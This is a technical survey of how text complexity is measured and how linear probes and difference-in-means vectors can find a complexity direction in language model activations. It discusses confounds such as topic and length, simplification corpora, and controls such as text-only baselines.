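Asking readers how hard a text is seems the obvious alternative. One large collection, CLEAR, avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently by showing annotators two excerpts and asking which is easier. It contains about 111,000 such choices for 4,700 excerpts. A Bradley–Terry model then gives each excerpt a score s such that the probability of excerpt i being judged easier than excerpt j is

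exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

These scores are continuous, which suits a linear probe.

But readers consider more than wording when they judge how hard a text is. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) categorized the reasons people gave for labeling 90 answers to "why" questions as elementary, high-school or graduate level. Wording was the most common reason, but annotators often justified the two higher levels by where the topic belongs in the curriculum, and the elementary level by the use of examples and analogies. The sample is small and comes from one dataset, but readers probably can't ignore what a text is about when they judge its difficulty.

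Proficiency levels have a more definite standard. The Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR) describes six levels of skill in a foreign language, from A1 for beginners to C2 for near-native speakers. In *Ace-CEFR* (2025), Kogan, Schumacher and colleagues had experienced language teachers and other experts assign levels to 890 short English passages, averaging 12 words. The two main raters agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. A new expert using the same guidelines had a mean squared error of 0.75, or a typical error of almost one level. We should not expect even a perfect probe to match one expert's labels much more closely than another expert does.

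The raters chose the level at which a learner could be expected to produce the text. This is usually higher than the level needed to read it, because people usually understand more of a foreign language than they can use. Idioms also count as advanced under this criterion. "Get off your high horse" consists of short, common words, but few beginners would say it.

This dataset also shows why readability formulas suit long texts better than short ones. "The cat is here" is at level A1 and "His ire is epic" at C1 or C2, but their words have the same lengths, so Coleman–Liau gives both sentences the same score. Such coincidences tend to average out over hundreds of words. Even in this dataset, average word length correlated with the level at 0.67 and the logarithm of sentence length in letters at 0.75.

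### Trained models and language models as judges

A researcher can also train a model to imitate human labels and use it on new texts. Kogan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, first on 10,000 passages labelled by a larger model and then on 445 labelled by experts. Its mean squared error on the other 445 expert-labelled passages was 0.37, about half that of a new human expert. A regression on word and sentence length had an error of 0.81. The large model PaLM 2 had an error of 0.48 when given examples and separate prompts for words and phrases, but 1.45 without examples. Before computing the final results, Kogan and colleagues had experts recheck the models' worst predictions and correct the labels where needed, which may make the models look somewhat more accurate than they are.

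Belem and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, covering five collections of English texts. The table gives some of their rank correlations (Kendall's tau) between the measures and the labels, with signs adjusted so that a positive value means agreement. If there are no ties, a value of 0.5 means the measure puts 75% of text pairs in the same order as the labels.

| Measure | Science summaries | CLEAR excerpts | GPT-4 explanations | Human explanations | School science |
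|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of difficult words | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Dale–Chall | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| SMOG | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Coleman–Liau | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| ReadMe++ (trained on CEFR levels) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no examples | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

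Llama does best on four of these collections and is a close second on the fifth. The formulas vary much more from one collection to the next. On GPT-4's explanations, word count reached 0.46 and beat every formula, because readers found the longer explanations harder. A probe trained on those labels could therefore succeed partly by detecting length.

A trained model's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Belem and colleagues also tried two models from the same family, one for "readability" and one for "professionalism", meaning the expertise a text demands. The readability model had correlations of 0.00 on both sets of explanations, probably because it responds to clarity and grammar, and nearly all the texts were clear and grammatical. The professionalism model had correlations of 0.51 and 0.67.

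Scores from a language model depend on the instructions. In the best prompt that Cachola and colleagues found, the lowest score means a text requires expert background knowledge, and the highest means the general population can read it. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.45 to 0.56, depending on the model, compared with 0.37 for the best formula. But a scale defined this way measures the difficulty of the subject at least as much as that of the prose. Language models also tend to use only part of the scale they are given. When Belem and colleagues asked for a score from 0 to 100, three values made up 81% of the answers on the school science texts, which leaves little variation for a linear probe to predict within each group.

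Automatic scorers also give a number to text that makes no sense. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) scored steered summaries with two trained models, the first of which predicts a US grade from 1 to 18. They checked the second model against GPT-5-mini on 250 summaries, and the average scores from these two scorers mostly rose and fell together as the steering changed. This supports using the second model to compare groups of summaries, but not individual ones. At the strongest settings, the summaries became repetitive and unfaithful to the article, but both scorers still rated them between simple and complex.

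### How the label shapes the direction

For a linear probe, one can work out exactly how the label enters the result. Let H be the matrix of activations, with one row per text and the averages subtracted, and let y be the list of labels. With a penalty of strength λ on large weights, the best weights are

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy

The labels appear only once, as a factor on the right. If the label is a weighted sum of two quantities, the probe is therefore the same weighted sum of the probes for each. For the Flesch–Kincaid grade, with the same texts and penalty throughout,

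w(grade) = 0.39 × w(words per sentence) + 11.8 × w(syllables per word)

A "complexity direction" trained on Flesch–Kincaid labels is therefore a blend of a sentence-length direction and a word-length direction. It may also draw on genre or topic if these help predict the two lengths, but the labels don't train it to represent any other aspect of difficulty. A researcher can train a separate probe for each length without losing information, and can then check whether the two directions align.

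The same arithmetic applies to ratings. If a score averages a rating for sentence structure and a rating for domain specificity (how far a text belongs to a specialist field), half of the probe is a probe for domain specificity. The probe will point partly from a text about football towards one about kidney disease, even if both use equally plain words. Scores that combine several ratings, such as the six-part GPT-4.1-mini score in one probing experiment, therefore need checking part by part.

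Readability formula scores also depend on topic, because medical texts, for example, contain long words. But this link is a correlation in the data, and a researcher can weaken it by choosing texts in which topic and word length vary independently. A rating of conceptual complexity includes topic by definition, so choosing different unmatched texts can't make it a measure of linguistic complexity.

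Measuring conceptual complexity separately from wording is just as difficult. Khovansky and Mukhanov (2026), in *Quantifying Meaning with SCAPE-T*, define semantic complexity as the length, per token, of the shortest code that would uniquely specify a text's meaning. They estimate it from how BERT's attention is distributed over a sentence. In 10,000 comparisons between a sentence from a children's story and one from a technical Wikipedia article, matched for word length, their measure correctly identified the technical sentence 78.5% of the time, 12.7 percentage points more often than the best alternative. Readability formulas did better without the matching, so word length must account for much of their success. But the two sources also differ in topic and genre, and the new measure could be detecting either of these instead of complexity.

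### Which label for which question

The best labels for testing whether a model represents wording are raw counts: words per sentence, syllables per word and the share of unfamiliar words, each with its own probe. A single grade combines these measures, so it is unclear which of them the probe has detected. Passages should be at least a few hundred words long. For single sentences, CEFR labels from experts, or from a model trained on expert labels, work better.

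Testing whether complexity has a direction distinct from content calls for pairs of texts with the same content, labeled by which version is simpler. If both versions express the same ideas, conceptual complexity contributes equally to their activations, and subtracting one activation from the other cancels it. Human ratings can then confirm that readers notice the difference between the versions, and readability formulas can show how much of it lies in sentence length and vocabulary.

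Human ratings are the right label for a study of how hard people will find a text, because that difficulty depends partly on the text's ideas. A study that uses these ratings can claim that its direction is independent of topic only if it tests this separately.

Steering experiments need several measures, because steering may change one measure and nothing else about the text. Tanprasert and Kauchak recommend reporting the components of the Flesch–Kincaid grade instead of the grade itself, which would at least show whether a model has only shortened its sentences. A trained model or language-model judge can assess vocabulary and idiom, and people should check a sample for sense and lost content. The judge should preferably differ from the model under study. If Llama rates the texts and the probe then reads Llama's activations, high accuracy may only mean that the probe has recovered Llama's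 own estimate of the texts' difficulty.

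## Collecting texts that differ in complexity but not in content

A difference-in-means vector contains every property on which the two groups of texts differ on average. If the complex texts are court judgments and the simple ones are bedtime stories, the vector mixes complexity with subject matter, the age of the audience and the length of the text. Subtracting the averages can't separate these properties, so what the vector represents depends on which texts are chosen. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (Velasco and Roque, 2025) makes the same objection to an earlier comparison of models trained on Wikipedia with models trained on children's books. Wikipedia and children's books also differ in topic, register and organisation, and any of these could explain the result.

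### How topic leaks into the vector

Suppose a text's activation is the sum of a common starting point b, a vector c if the text is complex, a vector t if it is about science, and some unrelated noise. If 70% of the complex texts and 40% of the simple texts are about science, the averages are

m₁ = b + c + 0.7t

m₀ = b + 0.4t

and the difference-in-means vector is

v = m₁ − m₀ = c + 0.3t

Suppose c has length 2, t has length 10, and the two are at right angles. The topic part of v then has length 3, and v has length √(2² + 3²), or about 3.61. The cosine of v with c is 2/3.61, or about 0.55, and with t it is about 0.83. The supposed complexity vector points more towards science than towards complexity, and steering with it would probably make a model write about experiments.

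Collecting more texts of the same kind doesn't help, because averaging removes the noise but not the 0.3t. To raise the cosine with c to 0.95 in this example, the shares of science have to differ by less than 7 percentage points. Small samples can exceed that limit even when the sources are balanced. If half the texts in each source are about science and a researcher draws 50 from each, the shares will typically differ by about 10 points by chance, which gives a cosine of 0.89.

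This problem affects linear probes less. Both groups contain science texts and other texts, so topic alone gives the activations a variance of about 22.5 along t within each group. If everything else adds a variance of 1 in each direction, dividing the gaps by the variances gives a weight of 2 for complexity and only 3/23.5, or 0.13, for topic. The probe is then almost parallel to c. But if every complex text is about science and no simple text is, a probe can't separate complexity from topic either.

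Content-matched pairs remove the problem at its source, because t cancels within each pair. Other properties may still change along with complexity, and the vector becomes

v = c + δ₁a₁ + δ₂a₂ + …

where each a is the vector for some other property, such as length, and each δ is the average change in that property within a pair. Flaws that vary at random from pair to pair mostly average out. If half the pairs are not simplifications at all, v is half as long but still points the same way. A flaw that recurs in the same direction stays in v however many pairs one collects.

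### Pairs written by people

Simple English Wikipedia, an edition for children and learners of English, has long been the most popular source of pairs because it is large and free. Researchers automatically match its sentences with those of the ordinary English Wikipedia. For *Problems in Current Text Simplification Research*, Xu, Callison-Burch and Napoles checked 200 pairs by hand from a collection of about 108,000. In 17% of them, the two sentences differed in meaning or only partly overlapped, and in another 33% the "simple" sentence was no simpler. The remaining half were real simplifications, but most left something out. A study of linguistic complexity needs pairs simplified purely through rewording, and these made up only 17% of the sample.

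Volunteers write Simple English Wikipedia without a fixed target level, and they rarely rewrite a whole article from the ordinary edition. *Align and Shine* (2026) reports the same two flaws in Vikidia, a multilingual encyclopedia for children. Its editors copied some sentences word for word from Wikipedia and wrote many others independently. The copied sentences only shorten the vector, but the independent ones are more harmful because writers for children may consistently choose different facts.

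Teachers and professional editors do better. In *OneStopEnglish corpus*, Vajjala and Lučić (2018) released for free use a collection of 189 Guardian articles, each rewritten by teachers at three levels for adult learners of English. The average Flesch–Kincaid grade rises from 6.4 at the elementary level to 8.2 at the intermediate level and 9.5 at the advanced level. In one article, the mayor of Amsterdam "assured" tourists in the advanced version and "told" them in the elementary one. Vajjala and Lučić's best text-only classifier identified the level of 78% of the texts, compared with 33% for guessing. Classifiers had reached about 90% on an older collection whose levels did not share articles. Vajjala and Lučić suggest that their collection is harder because its levels share topics, which would make sense if the earlier classifiers had relied partly on topic, but the collections differ in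 other ways too.

Simplification may also affect predictability differently in the two sources. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) compares the average surprisal of their words, meaning how unexpected each word is given the words before it. The simplified sentences from Wikipedia are shorter and use more common words, but have higher average surprisal than the originals. In the OneStop texts, simplification lowers surprisal. Since a language model's main task is predicting the next word, its activations probably depend on how predictable a text is. Complexity vectors from the two sources could therefore include predictability with opposite signs.

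Newsela, an American education company, produces the largest set of professional rewrites. Xu and colleagues describe 1,130 of its news articles, each with four simplified versions for different school grades. The average sentence shrinks from 23 words in the originals to 12 in the simplest versions, and the number of distinct words falls by almost half. Each grade label applies to a whole article, so splitting the articles into sentences produces some pairs with different labels but identical text. For example, two sentences in an article about reading scores are the same in the grade 7 and grade 6 versions.

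Newsela's editors also delete many sentences. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Discourse Level Factors for Sentence Deletion in Text Simplification*, matched the sentences of 50 articles by hand to those in their simplified versions. On average, 17.2% of an article's original sentences had no counterpart in the version for middle schools, and 44.8% had none in the version for elementary schools. Editors more often cut sentences that elaborated on another sentence, and mostly kept those that carried the main points. A vector computed from whole articles will therefore also capture how detailed the text is.

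Deletion can also create a small difference in topic between the original and simplified texts. Zhong and colleagues estimated automatically that the elementary versions keep about 80% of sentences about science and 69% of those about law. If the originals had equal numbers of each, science would make up 54% of the remaining sentences, so a researcher who pools sentences instead of pairing them would get an imbalance of 4 points. In the example above, this would lower the cosine only to 0.98, so the missing detail is a bigger concern than the difference in topic.

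Single sentences leave less room for omissions. *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (2023) lists ASSET, a free collection of 2,359 Wikipedia sentences, each with ten simplifications written by crowdworkers. Crowdworkers make mistakes, though. In an older collection of the same type, Wegmann and Nguyen (*Does It Capture STEL?*, 2021) found a simplified sentence that contained the phrase "forty-nine type of pipefish" and had lost its full stop. In another pair, the original sentence mentioned monitoring patients for liver damage and other side effects, but the simplified one mentioned only checking the liver. If such mistakes occur mainly in the simplified sentences, the vector will reflect carelessness as well as complexity.

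### Rewrites by a language model

A language model can produce matched texts on any topic and in any quantity. Velasco and Roque had Llama 3.1 8B simplify educational web pages containing 2 billion tokens. They gave it one paragraph at a time, because it tended to summarise longer documents. When a rewrite was much shorter or longer than its original, they removed both. The result keeps its length far better than human simplifications do:

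| Collection | Who simplified | Words, most complex → simplest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentence pairs | Volunteers | 2.65 → 2.18 million in total | −18% |
| OneStopEnglish | Teachers | 820 → 533 per article | −35% |
| Newsela | Editors | 1,152 → 676 per article | −41% |
| Educational web paragraphs | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.57 → 1.44 billion in total | −8% |

LARFT found that activations carry information about text length from the early layers onwards, so a difference in length between two versions of an article could be mistaken for a difference in complexity. Cutting both versions to the same number of words makes their content differ, because the first 500 words of the long version cover less of the story than the first 500 of the short one.

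A simplified text can be about as long as the original and still leave out facts. In one of Velasco and Roque's own examples, the simplified version omits that the writer is sitting in an office. They also compared the two versions using sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. In 79% of the pairs, the similarity was above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is identical. This is a weak check for missing facts, because a paragraph that loses one detail can still score high.

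For *German4All* (Anschütz, Pham and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 rewrote over 26,000 paragraphs from the German Wikipedia at five levels, from easy language for people with reading difficulties (level 1) to academic prose (level 5). Sixteen native speakers checked a sample of 75 rewrites for lost facts, added facts and the right level, and a second language model checked the whole set. The native speakers agreed moderately on what was lost or added but hardly at all on whether the level was right. Both checks found the most losses at the two lowest levels. GPT-4 also added embellishments and facts at the higher levels and explanations at the lowest. A vector from level 1 to level 5 would therefore partly reflect a difference in the amount of information, even though one model wrote every version from the same source.

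The two datasets also differ in who or what wrote the texts, which matters for a complexity vector. In Velasco and Roque's pairs, people wrote every complex text and Llama wrote every simple one. If a model represents machine-written prose differently from human prose, that whole difference goes into v, and adding more pairs won't average it out. In German4All, GPT-4 wrote all five levels, so any trace it leaves equally at every level cancels, but traces that appear only in its simple or only in its academic prose remain. Using the model under study to write the texts adds another risk, because it may assign unusually high probability to its own wording.

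### STEL and STEL-Or-Content

Wegmann and Nguyen developed STEL to test whether a representation of sentences captures style when content is held constant. Each item consists of two pairs of paraphrases. The first might be "The doctor gave her something for the pain" (A1) and "The physician prescribed an analgesic to alleviate her discomfort" (A2), and the second a plain and an elaborate sentence about the *Odyssey* (S1 and S2). The task is to match each *Odyssey* sentence with the medical sentence in the same style. A method that measures similarity between sentences pairs A1 with S1 and A2 with S2 if

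(1 − sim(A1, S1))² + (1 − sim(A2, S2))² < (1 − sim(A1, S2))² + (1 − sim(A2, S1))²

If one uses squared straight-line distances between activations instead of these terms, the rule simplifies to

(A2 − A1) · (S2 − S1) > 0

This is a weak version of the shift claim, since the shifts in the two pairs only have to be less than 90 degrees apart.

To contrast simple with complex text, STEL uses Wikipedia sentences and crowdworkers' simplifications of them. BERT got 68% of these items right, RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT) got 54%, and comparing average word length got 59%. Guessing would get 50%. Both models date from before 2020 and are tiny by current standards, so these figures are of historical interest.

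Even people found the items hard. Wegmann and Nguyen showed each of 1,195 items to five native speakers and kept the 815 for which at least three chose the intended answer. This filter is lenient, because an item would pass half the time if all five people guessed. If the clear items always passed and people guessed on the others, about 36% of the original items were clear, and nearly half of the 815 kept were unclear. Even a perfect method would then score only about 76% on the kept items. The assumption is crude, but a later error analysis is consistent with it. In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) inspected 96 items on which training had changed a model's answer and found 79 ambiguous.

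The same work introduced a harder test, STEL-Or-Content, in which the sentence with the same style has different content. It replaces the elaborate *Odyssey* sentence with A2, so the method must match the plain medical sentence A1 with either its own elaborate paraphrase or the plain sentence about the *Odyssey*. On the complexity items, RoBERTa chose the sentence in the same style only 1% of the time. Wegmann and colleagues then trained it to recognise Reddit posts by the same author, with wrong answers drawn from the same conversation so that topic would help little. This training raised the score to 24% on complexity, and from 9% to 69% on formal against informal language. Before the training, RoBERTa scored 73% on the ordinary complexity items in this work, against 54% in the earlier one, so figures from the two are not comparable.

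Complexity could still have a direction despite these low scores, because the test compares whole vectors, which differ mostly by content. In the earlier example, changing a text's complexity moves its activation by 2 and changing its topic moves it by 10. The paraphrase is then always closer, so the method fails every item, even though projecting the activations onto c would separate the two levels perfectly. STEL-Or-Content would be more useful if run on the projections alone, to see whether the score rises well above 50%.

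### What the pairs hold constant

Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, first show that vectors meant to represent only style still contain information about content. They wrote simple positive and negative sentences about food and drink and embedded them with the style representations of Wegmann and colleagues. A probe on these vectors told sentences about food from those about drink 96% of the time.

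They then tried to separate content from style themselves, using 20,000 English news headlines. For each headline, Llama 3.1 8B wrote one version with the same content in a different style, and another in the original style but about universities. They trained a network to split each headline's embedding into a content part and a style part. Headlines with the same content had to get similar content parts, headlines with the same style had to get similar style parts, and the two parts together had to reproduce the original embedding.

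The reconstruction worked well, but the separation of style from content did not. The style part mostly captured the order of grammatical parts in a sentence, regardless of the words that filled them. When Wibisono and Wang combined the content of one headline with the style of another, the result often made no sense. A headline about a court ruling on New York's electoral districts became "'Nodes' NYC courting's become last of state district judges".

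Their instructions to Llama largely explain this. They had asked it to write headlines in the same style by strictly preserving the grammatical skeleton, so that skeleton was the only thing all such pairs reliably shared. The same method succeeded on artificial reviews of food and drink, where a probe on the style part correctly distinguished food from drink only 52% of the time. The headline evidence is a handful of printed examples, and real headlines are also harder than template sentences. Still, text pairs made by asking a model to "simplify by using shorter sentences" will probably produce a vector for sentence length.

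### Building and checking a set of pairs

No existing collection avoids all of these flaws. The following procedure combines the precautions above with some further checks.

1. **Choose varied sources.** Take paragraphs from many topics and several genres, and remove headings, lists, links and tables. Rewrite one paragraph at a time, then join the rewrites into passages of a few hundred words.
2. **Rewrite both versions.** Have the same writer produce a simple and a complex version of each paragraph, so that traces of the writer appear on both sides. If the writer is a language model, it should not be the one under study, and a second model or a person should write part of the set. The instructions should ask for all the facts, no new ones and a similar length, without prescribing a single way to simplify.
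3. **Filter in pairs.** Remove near-copies and pairs whose lengths differ by more than about 10%. Always drop both versions, or the topics will become unbalanced.
4. **Check the facts.** Ask people, or a language model other than the writer, to list what each version contains that the other lacks. Test the model first on rewrites whose errors people have already marked, as Anschütz and colleagues did.
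5. **Check the level.** Show both versions to five readers in random order and ask which is simpler. Keep a pair only if all five choose the intended one. Guessing passes this test about 3% of the time, against 50% for a simple majority.
6. **Look for other differences.** Train a classifier to tell the two versions apart from properties that should not have changed, such as total length, formatting, spelling errors and the number of names and figures. Its accuracy on new pairs should be close to 50%.
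7. **Build control vectors.** Have the writer paraphrase human texts without changing their level, and subtract the average activation of the originals from that of the paraphrases. This gives a vector for machine rewriting. Pairs that differ in length at the same level give a vector for length. A high cosine between either of these and the complexity vector is a warning, though not proof, that the pairs are flawed.
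8. **Repeat with other texts.** Compute the vector on half of the topics and see whether it orders the pairs from the other half correctly, keeping all versions of an article in the same half. Then compare it with a vector from OneStopEnglish. Teachers wrote those texts, so close agreement between the two vectors would be hard to explain by traces of a language model. It would say less about length, unless the new pairs are free of the large cuts in the teachers' versions.

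## Predicting complexity from activations

A researcher who has texts labeled for complexity can test the prediction claim, that a linear probe comes close to the measured complexity of new texts. Fitting the probe is quick. It is harder to show that a good score comes from complexity rather than from something correlated with it, and researchers who publish complexity probes have mostly skipped this step.

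### Fitting the probe

The researcher runs every text through the model and saves one vector per text from each layer, usually the activation at the last token. It helps if the texts end in a similar way. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the activation at the end of whole sentences, where the token is generally a punctuation mark. If the researcher instead cuts texts off after a fixed number of tokens, one may end on "the" and another on "mitochondrial", and the vectors will also carry information about those words. Averaging over all tokens reduces the influence of any single word but includes the opening tokens, where the model has processed almost none of the text.

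A model with 26 layers gives 26 probes, one per layer. Reporting only the best test score inflates the result, because that score is partly due to luck. If all layers were equally good and each correlation had an independent standard error of 0.02, the best would look about 0.04 better than it is. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, and choosing the layer on separate texts avoids it. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, chose the layer on 20% of their held-out questions and reported accuracy on the other 80%. In the five models they tried, the best layer for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was 56 to 70% of the way through. *Classifying German Language Proficiency Levels Using Large Language Models* (2025) probes only the last layer for the CEFR level of German texts, which avoids the choice but may miss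 a better layer.

Without a penalty on large weights, a linear probe on Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 numbers can usually match the labels of 2,000 training texts exactly, even if the labels are random. Ridge regression, the usual remedy, adds λ times the squared length of w to the error. If the numbers in the activation are uncorrelated and each has variance s² over n texts, the penalty multiplies every weight by

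ns² / (ns² + λ)

With s² = 1 and λ = 100, this factor is 0.67 for 200 texts and 0.9996 for 250,000, so the penalty has a large effect in a small study and almost none in a very large one. Because the penalty shrinks the weights of low-variance numbers most, Wang and colleagues first rescaled every number to the same variance, using averages from the training texts only.

The test texts should come from documents that weren't used to train the probe. Two passages from the same contract share a topic, a style and probably a label, so training on one and testing on the other can overstate the probe's accuracy on new documents. Reporting both the correlation with the labels and the typical error is useful, because a probe whose predictions are all two grades too high can still have a perfect correlation.

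### Early probes of BERT and GPT-2

Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022), in *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, trained probes for complexity on BERT and GPT-2. Their English data were sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* that twenty people had each rated from 1 (not complex) to 7 (very complex). The researchers labelled sentences below the average rating simple and the rest complex, giving 592 of each. This split discards much of the information in the ratings, since a sentence just above the average gets the same label as the most complex one.

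The probe beat a classifier based on TF-IDF, a form of word count that gives more weight to words found in few texts. The probe's accuracy stayed high in nearly every layer of the language model. But because the probe was a neural network with a hidden layer of 100 units, its success could not show that complexity is a direction in the activations.

The complex sentences averaged 24.84 words and the simple ones 13.95. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that the models might therefore encode complexity only as sentence length. If lengths within each group had a standard deviation of 7 words, for example, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would classify about 78% of sentences correctly. The TF-IDF baseline doesn't rule this out, because TF-IDF scores are usually rescaled to make long and short texts comparable, which hides much of the difference in length. BERT and GPT-2 also add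 a different vector at each position in a text, so even an average over tokens contains information about how many there were. A comparison with a classifier given only the number of words would have been more informative.

In the same work, a probe for whether an image caption was ambiguous consistently beat the 50% expected from guessing. This does not show that BERT represents ambiguity, because the word-count classifier did about as well, and in one setting it reached 66% against the probe's 58%. The classifier relied partly on words such as "man" and "woman", which were more common in the unambiguous captions.

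### AdaptiveK

The largest test of complexity in activations was a by-product of work on sparse autoencoders. These networks usually describe every activation with the same number of features. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, wanted theirs to use more features for complex texts and fewer for simple ones, so they needed a quick estimate of complexity. They cut 250,000 training passages and 10,000 test passages, each 1,024 tokens long, from the Pile, a public collection that mixes scientific papers, computer code, court opinions, emails and web pages. GPT-4.1-mini then scored every passage from 0 to 10 as a weighted average of six ratings:

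| Rating | Weight | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical complexity | 20% | Uncommon and long words, technical terms |
| Syntactic complexity | 20% | Sentence length, nested clauses |
| Conceptual density | 25% | Number and abstraction of ideas |
| Domain specificity | 15% | Specialist knowledge the reader needs |
| Logical structure | 10% | Length and complexity of reasoning |
| Contextual dependencies | 10% | References and background left unstated |

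Yao, Zhang and Du used ridge regression to predict this score from the last-token activation in each of eight models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. They tried seven penalties from 0.001 to 1,000, and the choice made almost no difference, as one would expect with so many passages. In Gemma 2 2B, the typical error was 1.1935 with the best penalty and 1.1937 with most of the others.

To see whether a straight-line relationship was enough, they compared the linear probe with two non-linear ones on the smallest model, Pythia 70M. One was a neural network with 256 hidden units and the other combined many decision trees:

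| Probe | Correlation | Rank correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.72 | 0.76 | 1.41 |
| Neural network | 0.74 | 0.77 | 1.37 |
| Boosted trees | 0.71 | 0.74 | 1.42 |

A correlation of 0.72 means that the linear probe explains about 52% of the variance in the scores. Combined with the probe's typical error of 1.41, this implies that the scores have a standard deviation of about 2.0, which is the typical error from giving every passage the average score.

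Larger models gave more accurate predictions, but only up to 2 billion parameters. Yao, Zhang and Du describe accuracy as improving with model size, but the error they report was higher in Gemma 2 9B (1.27) than in Gemma 2 2B (1.19), and higher in Qwen 3 14B (1.24) than in Qwen 3 8B (1.09). Accuracy also varied by layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation rose from 0.766 at layer 4 to 0.814 at layer 22, then fell to 0.801 at layer 24.

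They also reduced Gemma's activations to their principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A probe on the top 200 components had a correlation of 0.72 and one on the top 400 had 0.76, compared with 0.79 for the full activation. They conclude from all these results that text complexity is "linearly encoded" in language models.

### How far the AdaptiveK result reaches

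If "linearly encoded" means only that a weighted sum of activations predicts the score fairly well, the conclusion is correct. This doesn't imply that the models have a direction for complexity distinct from content.

Vocabulary and sentence structure make up only 40% of the score. Another 15% is domain specificity, or how far a text belongs to a specialist field. The largest part, conceptual density, also depends on the text's subject. Technical terms count toward both lexical complexity and domain specificity. Because a linear probe blends the parts of its label, the way the score is defined makes this "complexity direction" partly a direction for specialist subjects.

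The choice of texts makes the problem worse. One printed example, scored 9.1, comes from a physics paper on supersymmetry, while another, scored 5.2, is a set of discussion questions about a novel. A probe could tell these apart by detecting physics. If half the variance in the scores lay between the Pile's different sources, a probe that only recognised each passage's source and predicted that source's average score would have a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, almost exactly the result for Pythia. Nobody has published the true share. Yao, Zhang and Du could have measured it by predicting the score from the source alone, but they report no such baseline, and none based on word length or sentence length. Passage length can't explain their result, because every passage has the same number of tokens.

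The similar performance of linear and non-linear probes doesn't rule out this explanation either. A probe that adds up separate topic features, each weighted by the typical complexity of texts on that topic, is already linear, so a neural network would perform little better. The comparison is evidence about whether the relationship is linear, though only in the smallest model, and it cannot identify which property the probe has found.

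Yao, Zhang and Du also cite as confirmation the fact that most test passages have scores that differ from the prediction by no more than 1.96 times the typical error. This is true of about 95% of passages for any probe whose errors are roughly normal. That includes a probe that predicts the average score for every passage, if the scores themselves are roughly normal. For Pythia, the interval extends 2.8 points either side of the prediction, covering more than half of the ten-point scale.

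The principal components were meant to show that the probe had not simply memorised its training data, but the test passages already rule that out. Needing hundreds of components is hardly evidence of a compact feature. The probe with 200 components has 91% of the full probe's correlation but explains only about 83% as much variance. The number of components is weak evidence of compactness either way, because the method ranks them by how much the activations vary along them and ignores complexity. The same 400 components could contain a single complexity direction spread thinly across them or hundreds of unrelated topic features. *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space* (2026), which links activations to people's brain responses to words, includes a check that would have helped here. It replaced the top 50 components with 50 random directions, which made almost no difference to its probe.

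The layer results also fit several explanations. The probe explains 59% of the variance at layer 4 and 66% at layer 22, so most of the information it uses is available early. That would be expected if the probe relied mostly on vocabulary and subject matter, but the model could also compute a text's complexity within a few layers.

*AdaptiveK* still shows that, in models from several families, a linear function of one activation predicts GPT-4.1-mini's overall rating of new passages from the same mixture, with a typical error of roughly 1.1 to 1.4 points out of ten. The samples are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Whether the estimate rests on wording or on topic may not matter for setting the number of features in an autoencoder, but anyone who wants a complexity direction for another purpose needs to know.

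### Comparing the probe with the text alone

The most important control is a baseline that predicts the label without using activations. Under the formal rule in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe counts as evidence of information inside the language model only if it beats both always predicting the most common label and the best classifier built from the text. That classifier receives word counts and simple features such as length and the number of digits.

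A study of emotions shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a linear probe had 63.6% accuracy at identifying which of ten emotions a description expressed, compared with 10% for guessing. A classifier using only word counts reached 54.6%, and a probe on the model's input vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached 54.5%. The words themselves were therefore enough to get about five-sixths of the improvement over guessing.

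For complexity, the text-only model should include at least words per sentence, syllables per word, the share of unfamiliar words and total length. The best test compares three regressions, fitted on these surface features, on the activations and on both. If they explain 50%, 66% and 67% of the variance in the labels, respectively, the activations add 17 percentage points to what the surface features explain, and the surface features add only one point to what the activations explain. The 17 points could reflect complexity, topic or anything else the simple counts miss. If the label is a readability formula, this test is pointless because the surface features reproduce the label exactly.

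A complexity probe should also be compared with the model's own surprisal, because complex texts often contain less predictable words and the probe could be measuring average surprisal indirectly. Surprisal is a single number that the model computes anyway. *Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) compared it with full activations as a predictor of how long people look at each word. In English, activations from early layers were better at predicting the length of the first glance at a word. For total reading time in one English corpus, however, surprisal reduced the squared error by 291, while the best layer's activation, with its 2,048 numbers, reduced it by only 198. In other languages, surprisal often matched or beat the activations.

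### Shuffled labels and untrained models

Another common control is to shuffle the training labels, refit the probe and test it on the real labels. In *From Encoding to Generation*, this reduced accuracy to 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy well above chance would reveal a mistake, such as test texts leaking into training. But this control can't show whether the original probe relies on complexity or topic, because shuffling breaks the label's link to both.

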